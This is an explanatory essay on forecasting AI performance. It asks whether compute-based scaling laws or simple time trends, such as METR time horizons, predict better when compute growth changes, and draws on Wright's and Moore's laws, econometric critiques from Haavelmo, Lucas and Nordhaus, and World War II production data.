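# Do scaling laws still predict AI performance when growth rates change?

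## Two ways to forecast AI performance

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) performance use one of two methods. The first plots the performance of past systems against the date and extends the line, which gives a time trend. The second fits a relation, called a scaling law, between performance and inputs such as the amount of computing used in training, then predicts performance for an assumed growth in those inputs.

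Between 2019 and 2025, both methods gave much the same forecast because computing and performance each grew at a nearly constant pace. The forecasts diverge when growth in the inputs speeds up or slows down. The time trend continues at its old rate, while the scaling-law forecast changes with the inputs. A scaling law that researchers fitted during years of steady growth might describe how computing causes performance, in which case it should still hold when the pace changes. But it might only record that the two rose together, and then extending the time trend could predict performance as well or better.

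### Growth rates and straight lines

Suppose a quantity grows fourfold every year, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. On an ordinary chart, the curve gets steeper each year and the early values are hard to tell apart. The natural logarithms of these values are 0, 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16, which rise by about 1.39 each year, so the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

The slope of that line, 1.39 a year, is the growth rate. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or half a year here. A straight stretch of the line marks a growth regime, a period when the growth rate is roughly constant, and a bend means the growth rate has changed. The growth rate of the product of two quantities is the sum of their growth rates.

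### Lines drawn against the calendar

The best-known time trend comes from Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore noted that the cheapest way to make electronic components was then to put about 50 of them on one circuit, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. Ten more years of doubling would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore had drawn the line through five points, for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The article argued from manufacturing tolerances and yields that such a circuit was feasible, but the projection's only input was the date. The museum also records that in 1975 Moore changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which halved the growth rate from 0.69 to 0.35 per year. Nobody could have calculated the new rate from the old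 line.

Moore's law now has a general form that covers the cost of any technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost of one unit at time t, p(0) is the cost at the start, and μ is the growth rate, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. Solar modules have fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980, so their μ is about −0.1.

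The most widely quoted time trend in AI has the same shape. METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this "time horizon":

ln h = a + g · T

Here h is a model's time horizon, T is its release date, a is a constant and g is the growth rate. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, so g is about 1.22 per year and the time horizon multiplies by about 3.4 each year. The equation does not include computing power, spending or the number of researchers.

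### Laws with causes in them

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different account of falling costs, in which the calendar plays no part. Wright's law makes cost a power of cumulative production:

c(x) = c(1) · x^(−w)

Here, x is the total number of units that manufacturers have made, c(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and w is the exponent. When w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the unit cost by a fifth, whether the doubling takes ten years or six months.

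The exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one percent change in an input. At w = 0.32, cost falls by about 0.32 percent when cumulative production rises by one percent. A power law is a relation whose elasticity is the same at every scale, so it is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

Neural scaling laws use the same mathematics. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

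L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. If α were 0.32, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by a fifth, as in Wright's law. The formula also adds E, the minimum error that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

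Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, is roughly C = 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A scaling law can fit the data well without being structural. A structural law describes how inputs cause performance, so it still holds when the inputs follow a new path. AI scaling laws have one advantage over Wright's law here, because researchers can vary compute separately from time. A laboratory can train a small model and a large one in the same month with the same recipe, whereas no one can repeat the history of aircraft manufacturing with half the output to test Wright's law.

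### Three measures of performance

The L in the formula above is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the loss is its average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

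Those are small steps for such large differences in ability, and nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from the 0.76 in advance. OpenAI acknowledges other gaps. Laboratories test on different texts, so their figures are not comparable, and the floor E is unknown. Most seriously, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to figures in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

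Time horizon comes closer to useful work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(s · (ln h − ln t))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Here t is the time the task takes a human, and s sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/s). Kwa and colleagues found that, in practice, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes.

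A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often mistake it for the length of time the AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real research work are much shorter and grow more slowly.

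Imprecise estimates are the more immediate obstacle to detecting a change in the growth rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because the task set has too few tasks that the best models fail. Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty is large. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The slope of the trend is more certain than any single estimate, because an easy or hard batch of tasks shifts the estimates for all models together. But the slope can also change with the task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its task set.

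The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, spreads the risk over many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

score = σ(s · (θ − d))

This formula is nearly the same as METR's. The model's capability θ replaces the logarithm of the horizon, and the difficulty d of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) replaces the logarithm of human time. The fit estimates both capability and difficulty from the models' scores, without timing any humans. The original paper used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

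The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the ECI behaves like a logarithm, and its points per year serve as a growth rate.

A single number can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test of image understanding. The index also reflects any problems with the benchmarks, including developers' habit of training towards them. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, with many private benchmarks added, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*.

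### Better algorithms as extra compute

Developers buy more computing power and also learn to get more out of it. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute required to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this as growth in "effective compute", which doubles every 12 months if each year's innovations let researchers reach the same performance with half the previous year's compute. Effective compute is A · C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms.

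The yearly growth factors of A and C multiply. If training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute language models required to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. Their estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining.

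The idea is attractive because it lets one quantity represent two causes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for instance, writes time horizon as a function of A · C alone.

### Three ways for the pace to change

In a hypothetical example that leaves algorithms aside, the time horizon rises with the square root of training compute, an elasticity of 0.5. Compute grows fourfold a year, so the horizon doubles every year. Later, the horizon grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

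Developers may have slowed down, so that compute now only doubles each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the horizon then grows by the square root of 2, or 1.41 times a year. Alternatively, compute may still grow fourfold each year while the elasticity has fallen to 0.25. The horizon then grows by the fourth root of 4, which is also 1.41. A chart of horizon against date looks the same in both cases.

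The scaling law still holds when spending slows, but not when the elasticity falls. If spending slows, the law predicts the right horizon when given the new path of compute over time, while the old time trend overshoots. A law that fails under this change was not structural. If the elasticity falls, the law itself becomes wrong, and even perfect knowledge of future compute would not correct the forecast.

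Elasticities do change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with the LSTM, a design that the now-standard transformer replaced. At a very small scale, around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations that the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8, but the reduction was far greater at larger scales. A saving that grows with scale is a change in the exponent, which a single multiplier A cannot represent. The elasticity is also hard to estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12.

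The inputs that determine performance can also change. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes several changes that came within the same few months: more computing at the time of answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after pretraining, and written-out reasoning. A law in pretraining compute has no term for any of these, so its predictions can fail even if its exponent stays the same. Forecasts based on time missed slightly too. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models up to the start of September 2024, and it was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

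## Why steady growth hides the difference between a trend and a cause

A forecaster might test whether computing power drives AI performance or only rises alongside it by checking whether past performance fits a curve against compute better than a curve against the date. If compute has grown at a constant rate, the two curves fit equally well, and more years of the same growth would not change that.

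### Sahal's result

The reason is a piece of algebra that Devendra Sahal published in 1979, in *A Theory of Progress Functions*. It starts from Wright's law, c = c(1) · x^(−w). If cumulative production x grows at a constant rate r, then x(t) = x(0) · e^(rt), and substituting this into the law gives

c(t) = c(1) · x(0)^(−w) · e^(−w·r·t)

The first two factors are constants, so cost falls exponentially with time. This is the general form of Moore's law, with a growth rate of μ = −w · r.

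Sahal pointed out that any two quantities that change exponentially over time are related by a power law, so a power law alone doesn't show that one causes the other. The exponent is the ratio of their growth rates. Suppose a town's population grows at a rate of 0.02 a year while the price of solar modules falls at 0.1 a year. Plotting price against population on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a slope of −5, even though the town has no effect on the price of solar modules.

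The ratio also appears in real data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) examines 51 products. The price of solar modules fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, a ratio of 0.38. Regressing changes in price on changes in cumulative production also gives an exponent of 0.38. For neoprene rubber, cost fell at 0.021 a year and cumulative production grew at only 0.015, which gives an exponent of about 1.4. Taken literally, that exponent means the cost of neoprene falls by more than 60% each time cumulative production doubles, but a doubling at that pace takes 46 years and the data cover only 13.

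Cumulative production smooths out most of the yearly jumps in an industry's output, which could otherwise help separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is roughly the variance of growth in yearly production multiplied by tanh(q/2), where q is the average growth rate of production. At q = 0.1, the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is only about a fifth of that in yearly production. With so little variation left, a forecast from Wright's law has nearly the same expected error as one from Moore's law, even if the forecaster knows future production exactly.

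Training compute is not a running total, so this kind of smoothing does not affect it. Sahal's algebra still applies whenever training compute grows at a steady rate.

### Time and compute in one equation

An obvious remedy is to put both explanations into one regression and estimate how much each contributes:

ln h = a + b · ln C + k · T

Here h is the time horizon, C is training compute and T is the date. The elasticity b measures the effect of compute, and k is the rate at which the horizon would grow if compute stood still, perhaps because researchers keep finding better algorithms. When compute grows at a constant rate r, its logarithm is ln C(0) + r · T, and the equation becomes

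ln h = [a + b · ln C(0)] + (b · r + k) · T

This is a straight line in time with slope b · r + k. Any values of b and k that give the same slope fit the data equally well, so the two can't be estimated separately. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity, and a larger sample does not remove it.

Growth is never exactly constant, so a statistics program will still return a value for each coefficient. Those values depend on small departures from the trend, which may be little more than measurement error. Training large and small models at the same time avoids the problem for pretraining loss, but it doesn't measure how fast the industry's algorithms would improve with less compute.

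### When compute growth halves

Suppose training compute has grown fourfold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.39 per year, and the time horizon has doubled every seven months, a rate of 1.19. Then compute growth slows to a doubling each year, half its earlier logarithmic rate.

The time trend does not account for the slowdown in compute growth. It assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, so it predicts just over five doublings in three years, or about 35-fold growth. If compute growth drives all of the gain, then k is zero and b is 1.19 divided by 1.39, or 0.86. In that case, the horizon's growth rate halves when compute's does, and its doubling time rises to 14 months. The horizon then grows about sixfold in three years, because halving a growth rate takes the square root of the growth factor, and the square root of 35 is about 6. From a starting point of ten hours,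 the time trend predicts a horizon of about 350 hours, and the compute law predicts about 60.

The sixfold figure rests on a strong assumption. Everything else that lengthens the horizon, including better algorithms and better training after pretraining, has to slow down in step with compute. That could happen if algorithmic research itself depends on compute, since fewer chips would then mean fewer experiments. If some of the progress continues regardless, the answer lies between the two extremes:

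| Elasticity b | Independent growth k | Three-year growth, compute 4x a year | Three-year growth, compute 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0 | 35x | 6x |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 35x | 12x |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 35x | 21x |
| 0 | 1.19 | 35x | 35x |

All four rows fit the years of steady growth equally well, and they would also be hard to tell apart soon after the slowdown. One year after it, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1.8, whereas the interval Lee reported for a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about 13.

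### Nordhaus's bias

Studies of learning curves often leave out the independent trend k, and so assume the top row of the table. The economist William Nordhaus (2014) argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that this omission usually makes learning look more powerful than it is.

Let cost fall at a rate d while production, and with it cumulative production, grows at a rate r. The true learning exponent is w, and k is the rate at which cost would fall anyway, through inventions, research or ideas from other industries:

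d = k + w · r

An analyst who omits k credits the whole decline to production and estimates the exponent as

d / r = w + k / r

The estimate is too high by k/r. In the AI example, where r is the growth rate of compute, an analyst who fits compute alone will always find an elasticity of 0.86, even if the true value is 0.25 and k/r adds the other 0.61.

Causation can also run from cost to production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. If e is the elasticity of demand and z is the growth in demand from other sources, such as rising incomes, then

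r = e · d + z

Solving the two equations together gives

fitted exponent = (k + w · z) / (z + e · k)

Nordhaus's 2011 summary of the argument gives an example in which the price elasticity of demand is e = 1, demand grows at a rate of z = 0.04 independently of price, and costs fall at a rate of k = 0.01 independently of production. If production has no effect on cost, so that the true learning exponent w is zero, the fitted exponent is still 0.2. Costs appear to fall by 13% because of each doubling of production, although they actually fall on their own and buyers respond. If w is 0.25, the fitted exponent is 0.4. Recovering w from cost and production data would require separate knowledge of k, e and z, so Nordhaus calls it impossible to distinguish learning from a time trend without further assumptions.

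Adding a time term to the regression does not make the estimate reliable. When Nordhaus regressed the productivity of American business from 1948 to 2007 on cumulative output alone, he got a learning coefficient of 0.278, with a standard error below 0.01. Sahal's ratio gives nearly the same figure without any learning, since productivity growth of 0.0105 a year divided by growth in cumulative output of about 0.039 a year is 0.27. When Nordhaus included time as well, the coefficient rose to 2.15. To match the observed growth, productivity would then have to fall by about 7% a year in the absence of learning, which is absurd. Across 34 industries, the correlation between the coefficients estimated with and without a time trend was 0.009.

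The evidence on specific technologies is more mixed. Jamasb (2007) agrees that simple learning curves overstate learning for energy technologies, especially newer ones. But Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues (2015), in *Bending the learning curve*, corrected for the effect of cost on demand and concluded that the learning rate for solar modules should be higher. The formula above assumes perfectly smooth growth, so feedback from demand causes no error in it unless k is also present. In practice, shocks to costs and sales can push the estimate either way. For instance, a lucky fall in cost may raise sales in the same year, and a regression would then misattribute the fall to the extra production.

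More capable AI models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute. Some of the correlation between compute and capability therefore comes from capability's effect on compute. A forecaster who attributes all of it to compute's effect on capability would overestimate both the gain from a larger compute budget and the setback from a smaller one.

### Autonomy

The general problem is an old one in economics. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked which relations in a set of data would still hold if the conditions that produced them changed. In one of his examples, a driver on a flat, dry road precisely measures how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The driver could use this relation to choose a speed, but would learn nothing from it about the engine, and the relation would break down as soon as some working part of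 the car changed.

Such a relation has little "autonomy", a term Haavelmo took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more, because each describes one part of the mechanism and holds whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo makes the idea precise by imagining all the structures an economy might plausibly have. A relation has more autonomy if it holds in a larger share of them.

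Combining two or more relations produces what Haavelmo calls a confluent relation, which is never more autonomous than the relations it combines. A scaling law in compute alone is an example. The formula for pretraining loss has separate terms for parameters and training tokens, and it becomes a law in compute only when combined with a second relation, the rule laboratories use to divide compute between larger models and more data. If laboratories run short of text, or choose smaller models because these cost less to run, that rule changes and the compute law fails, even if the original formula still holds.

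Steady growth easily produces confluent relations. Haavelmo gives the example of two variables that follow the linear trends m · t and n · t, so the first always equals m/n times the second. Sahal's ratio is the same relation, with logarithms as the variables. An equation of the same form could also describe a real mechanism, in which case it would hold for any path of the second variable. Whether it does "cannot be found by looking at the equation", because that depends on what would happen if the second variable left its trend.

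A confluent relation can have the wrong sign, as in Haavelmo's example based on Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates. Higher rates discourage borrowing and hold prices down. But suppose banks raise their rates whenever lending exceeds saving, which is also when prices rise. Prices and interest rates would then rise together year after year, and anyone who concluded that higher rates raise prices would cut rates to stop inflation.

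The same analysis explains why simple laws can fit so well for so long. Haavelmo separates a factor's potential influence, which is how much it could affect the outcome, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular data set it accounts for. A factor that has hardly moved has almost no factual influence, so researchers leave it out of the equation without worsening the fit. The supply of training text could be such a factor, since a law that omits it fits just as well while text is plentiful.

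### The Lucas critique

People are one reason why economic relations lack autonomy, since they adjust their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this into an objection to the large forecasting models of the time, which had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of outside influences including policy, θ is a list of estimated parameters and ε is random disturbance. To compare policies, economists changed the path of x and held θ fixed. But θ summarises the decisions of people who are trying to predict x. When the government adopts a new rule for setting x, those people make different decisions, so θ changes.

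The Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment or output, was the most prominent case. In Lucas's model, sellers notice that their own price has risen but cannot tell at once whether all prices have risen with it. They produce more when prices exceed what they expected:

output = normal output + s · (inflation − expected inflation)

If s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that sellers expect it, a plot of output against inflation shows a reliable slope of 0.5. Extending that line predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would raise output by 2%, but the gain disappears once sellers expect 6%. Expected inflation always affected output, but no one could see its effect while it stayed constant, much as steady compute growth hides k. The slope can also change, because if policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers learn to read a rise in their own price as inflation,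 and s falls.

Lucas also showed that the errors can be large. Earlier estimates of how a tax credit affects business investment assumed that firms expect the credit to last. But firms that know it is temporary have a reason to buy equipment before it ends. For a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave.

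The Lucas critique largely does not apply to short-term forecasts. Lucas observed that forecasters constantly re-estimated their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which worked well over short periods without requiring the equations to be structural. A time trend for AI can also work well over short periods if it is refitted every few months. But its accuracy over the next two quarters is little help in predicting what would happen if compute growth halved for three years.

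Lucas's argument applies to the relation between compute and capability across the whole industry, because people decide how to use the compute. If chips became scarce, laboratories might assign more researchers to efficiency. An elasticity estimated when chips were plentiful would then overstate how much the shortage hurts capability. The argument does not apply to the loss formula for a fixed training recipe, because that formula does not depend on what people expect about policy.

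### Causal laws can drift too

A law that includes a cause may still forecast no better than a time trend. Fertiliser causes crops to grow, but the benefit of another kilogram depends on the soil and shrinks as the farmer adds more. Similarly, compute can cause capability to rise even if its elasticity changes from one kind of model to the next. Lucas mentions technological change as a source of parameter drift unrelated to expectations.

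A fitted law may also be what economists call a reduced form, a summary of several deeper relations. Wright's law has an appealing explanation, that workers and firms learn by doing, but the same curve could arise in other ways. Lafond and colleagues cite an account in which experience leads firms to expect higher production, the prospect of larger sales gives them a reason to invest in research, and the research lowers costs. If that account is right, a government that bought a large batch of a product once, with no promise of further orders, would add to cumulative production without giving firms much reason to do more research, and costs would fall by less than the curve predicts.

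Haavelmo treats autonomy as relative, since a system of basic laws might itself follow from a still more basic one. The search for deeper relations therefore has no natural end, and deciding which relations to trust takes "intuition and factual knowledge". So it is useful to ask which changes a law should hold under. A compute law might hold when budgets shrink by half but fail when developers adopt a new architecture.

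Haavelmo also distinguishes a relation's autonomy from its persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. If a car's engine is sound and the road is flat, the relation between throttle and speed holds for hundreds of miles. A time trend in AI capability could likewise last for many years if the conditions behind it don't change. During those years, it could easily predict better than a causal model with a badly estimated elasticity.

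When conditions do change, the forecaster also needs to know why. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman considers the objection that Lucas's own method of evaluating policy is open to the Lucas critique. He responds by separating counterfactuals from forecasts and treating policy as a choice to be explained. For AI, "what if compute growth halved?" is a counterfactual that holds everything else fixed. A forecast has to allow for whatever caused the halving. Export controls might restrict the supply of chips while research continues at the same pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, the horizon would then grow 12-fold in three years, as in the second row of the table. But if compute growth halved because investors had lost confidence, they might cut research budgets as well. If that also halved k, the horizon would grow only sixfold with the same elasticity.

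## What happened to industrial cost curves when production changed pace

Manufacturers have recorded the costs and output of many products for decades, so researchers can test Wright's law and Moore's law by comparing their forecasts with what happened. In the largest tests, the two laws do almost equally well. But production of most of the goods in those tests grew steadily, and the laws should agree when growth is steady. The best evidence on what happens when production changes pace comes from the Second World War, when American factories expanded their output enormously and cut it again within a few years.

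### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The researchers tested each law with hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data up to some past year. For every feasible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data, predicted the cost in each later year, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

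Moore's law and Wright's law were two of the six candidates. A third, which Goddard proposed in 1982, makes cost depend on the current year's production, on the theory that making more at once is cheaper. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a mixture of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws that Nordhaus had studied.

The model that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors in its two coefficients offset each other while production grows steadily, but stop cancelling as soon as production departs from its old path.

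For the other five laws, the square root of the typical error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year ahead. With base-10 logarithms, this means a forecast was typically off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty.

Wright's law did best overall. Moore's law was slightly worse at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons, which suggests that past production matters as well as the current scale of output. But these differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

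### Putting solar panels and milk on one scale

An error of 20% would be unremarkable in a ten-year forecast of solar prices and extraordinary in one for milk. To pool such different products, a researcher needs to know how large an error to expect for each. Farmer and Lafond worked this out from a noisy version of Moore's law:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here p is the cost, μ is its average growth rate and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. This model is a random walk with drift. If costs jump one year, all later costs start from the new level rather than returning to the old trend line. A forecast therefore begins at the latest cost and adds μ for each year ahead.

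It can go wrong because of future shocks, or because the forecaster has misjudged μ. If the estimate of μ comes from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in μ. Farmer and Lafond set m at only 5 so that even short series would yield many forecasts. Ten years ahead, the two terms add up to 10 + 20 = 30, so the typical error is √30, or about 5.5, times a single year's shock. Solar modules have a K of 0.153, which gives a typical error of 0.84 in logarithms, or a factor of 2.3. Milk has a K of 0.023, which gives a typical error of 13%. Dividing each error by the size the formula predicts puts both products on the same scale.

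Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The scaled errors were close to the distribution they expected once they allowed for shocks that tend to persist from year to year. Some series contain clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Technologies whose costs fell faster were also less predictable, so a change in a fast trend can take longer to notice than its slope suggests. Transistor costs, for example, fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24.

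The sample makes time trends look somewhat better at predicting costs than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They used the complete series to decide which to remove, but a forecaster in the middle of the period could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

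### Why the two laws nearly tie

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with both laws on 51 of the 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Their forecasts for Wright's law were conditional, meaning they supplied the true future path of cumulative production and tested only whether the law predicted the right cost from it. They divided both laws' errors by the same K to make the results directly comparable.

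Even with this help, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. Its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The expected error of Wright's law explains the near-tie. If the law is correct, the expected squared error is

σ² · (τ + F²/P)

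where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks to cost. F is the total growth in the logarithm of cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the years used for fitting. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, F is τ · r and P is m · r². The r cancels, leaving τ + τ²/m, exactly as for Moore's law. So a tie under steady growth is what Lafond and colleagues should have found even if production really did cause every fall in cost.

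The formula also shows how a change in pace affects forecast error. If the growth rate of cumulative production doubles when the forecast begins, F doubles and F²/P quadruples, which raises the bracket from 30 to 90 for the ten-year forecast above. Wright's law would still be correct on average, but its typical error would be 1.7 times as large, because any mistake in the exponent applies to twice as much growth. If growth halves, the bracket falls to 15 and the forecast becomes more accurate.

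A time trend would instead be biased. For solar modules, with an exponent of 0.38 and cumulative production growing at 0.318 a year, halving that growth for a decade would leave prices 1.8 times as high as the trend predicted. That is a large error for an investor, but ten-year forecasts based on so little data are typically off by a factor of 2.3 anyway. If one industry's prices are noisy, they might not show which law was right, even after a long slowdown.

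Cumulative production grew unevenly for nine of the 51 products, including solar modules, wind turbines and hard disks, with a standard deviation of yearly growth above 0.12. Lafond and colleagues estimated that Wright's law left less of the yearly variation in cost unexplained for five of the nine, and Moore's law left less for the other four. Wright's law did clearly better for titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, with unexplained variation of 0.075 against 0.099 for Moore's law. Moore's law did better for laser diodes, with 0.202 against 0.227. Year-to-year swings are a weaker test than a lasting change in growth, and nine products are too few to show which law is better.

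Lafond and colleagues cite two studies that reached firmer conclusions, one for Wright's law and one against it. In 2008, Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend, but used different data and measured forecast length in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. In 2016, Magee and colleagues found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where inventive activity, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially. Wright's law would not predict this if patents are a fair measure of experience.

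Nagy and colleagues had already noted that the two laws would make different predictions if solar production suddenly sped up, since only Wright's law would then predict that prices would fall faster. Researchers would need data on many products whose production did not grow exponentially to tell the laws apart in general, and the database did not contain enough of them.

### American war production

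In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found such products in Second World War records. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States went on to make about two thirds of the equipment both sides produced.

The armed forces bought what the fighting required, so lower costs did little to raise demand, unlike in peacetime. Price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940. By March 1942 only three criteria were left: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost still had some influence, because officials might prefer the cheaper of two similar aircraft and an efficient firm could hope for repeat orders. But the armed forces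 needed bombers, fighters, ships and trucks at the same time, and most manufacturers were already working near full capacity, so officials had little room to shop around.

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout. This favours Wright's law, which predicts that costs fall as cumulative production grows, over Goddard's law, which predicts that costs rise when output drops. It doesn't rule out Moore's law, which predicts that costs fall over time.

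To separate time from experience, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer needed many products whose output had risen and fallen on different schedules. They assembled three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly aircraft, along with ships and Ford's military products
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives
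- monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department, seven of which they used in the main analysis

Their regression was

change in ln c = −k − w · (change in ln x) + v · (change in ln q) + noise

where c is unit cost or labour hours, x is cumulative production and q is the current month's production. The constant k is the rate at which cost falls however much the factory makes, w is the exponent of Wright's law, and v allows for economies of scale. Growth in cumulative production varied enough during the war for the regression to separate w from k.

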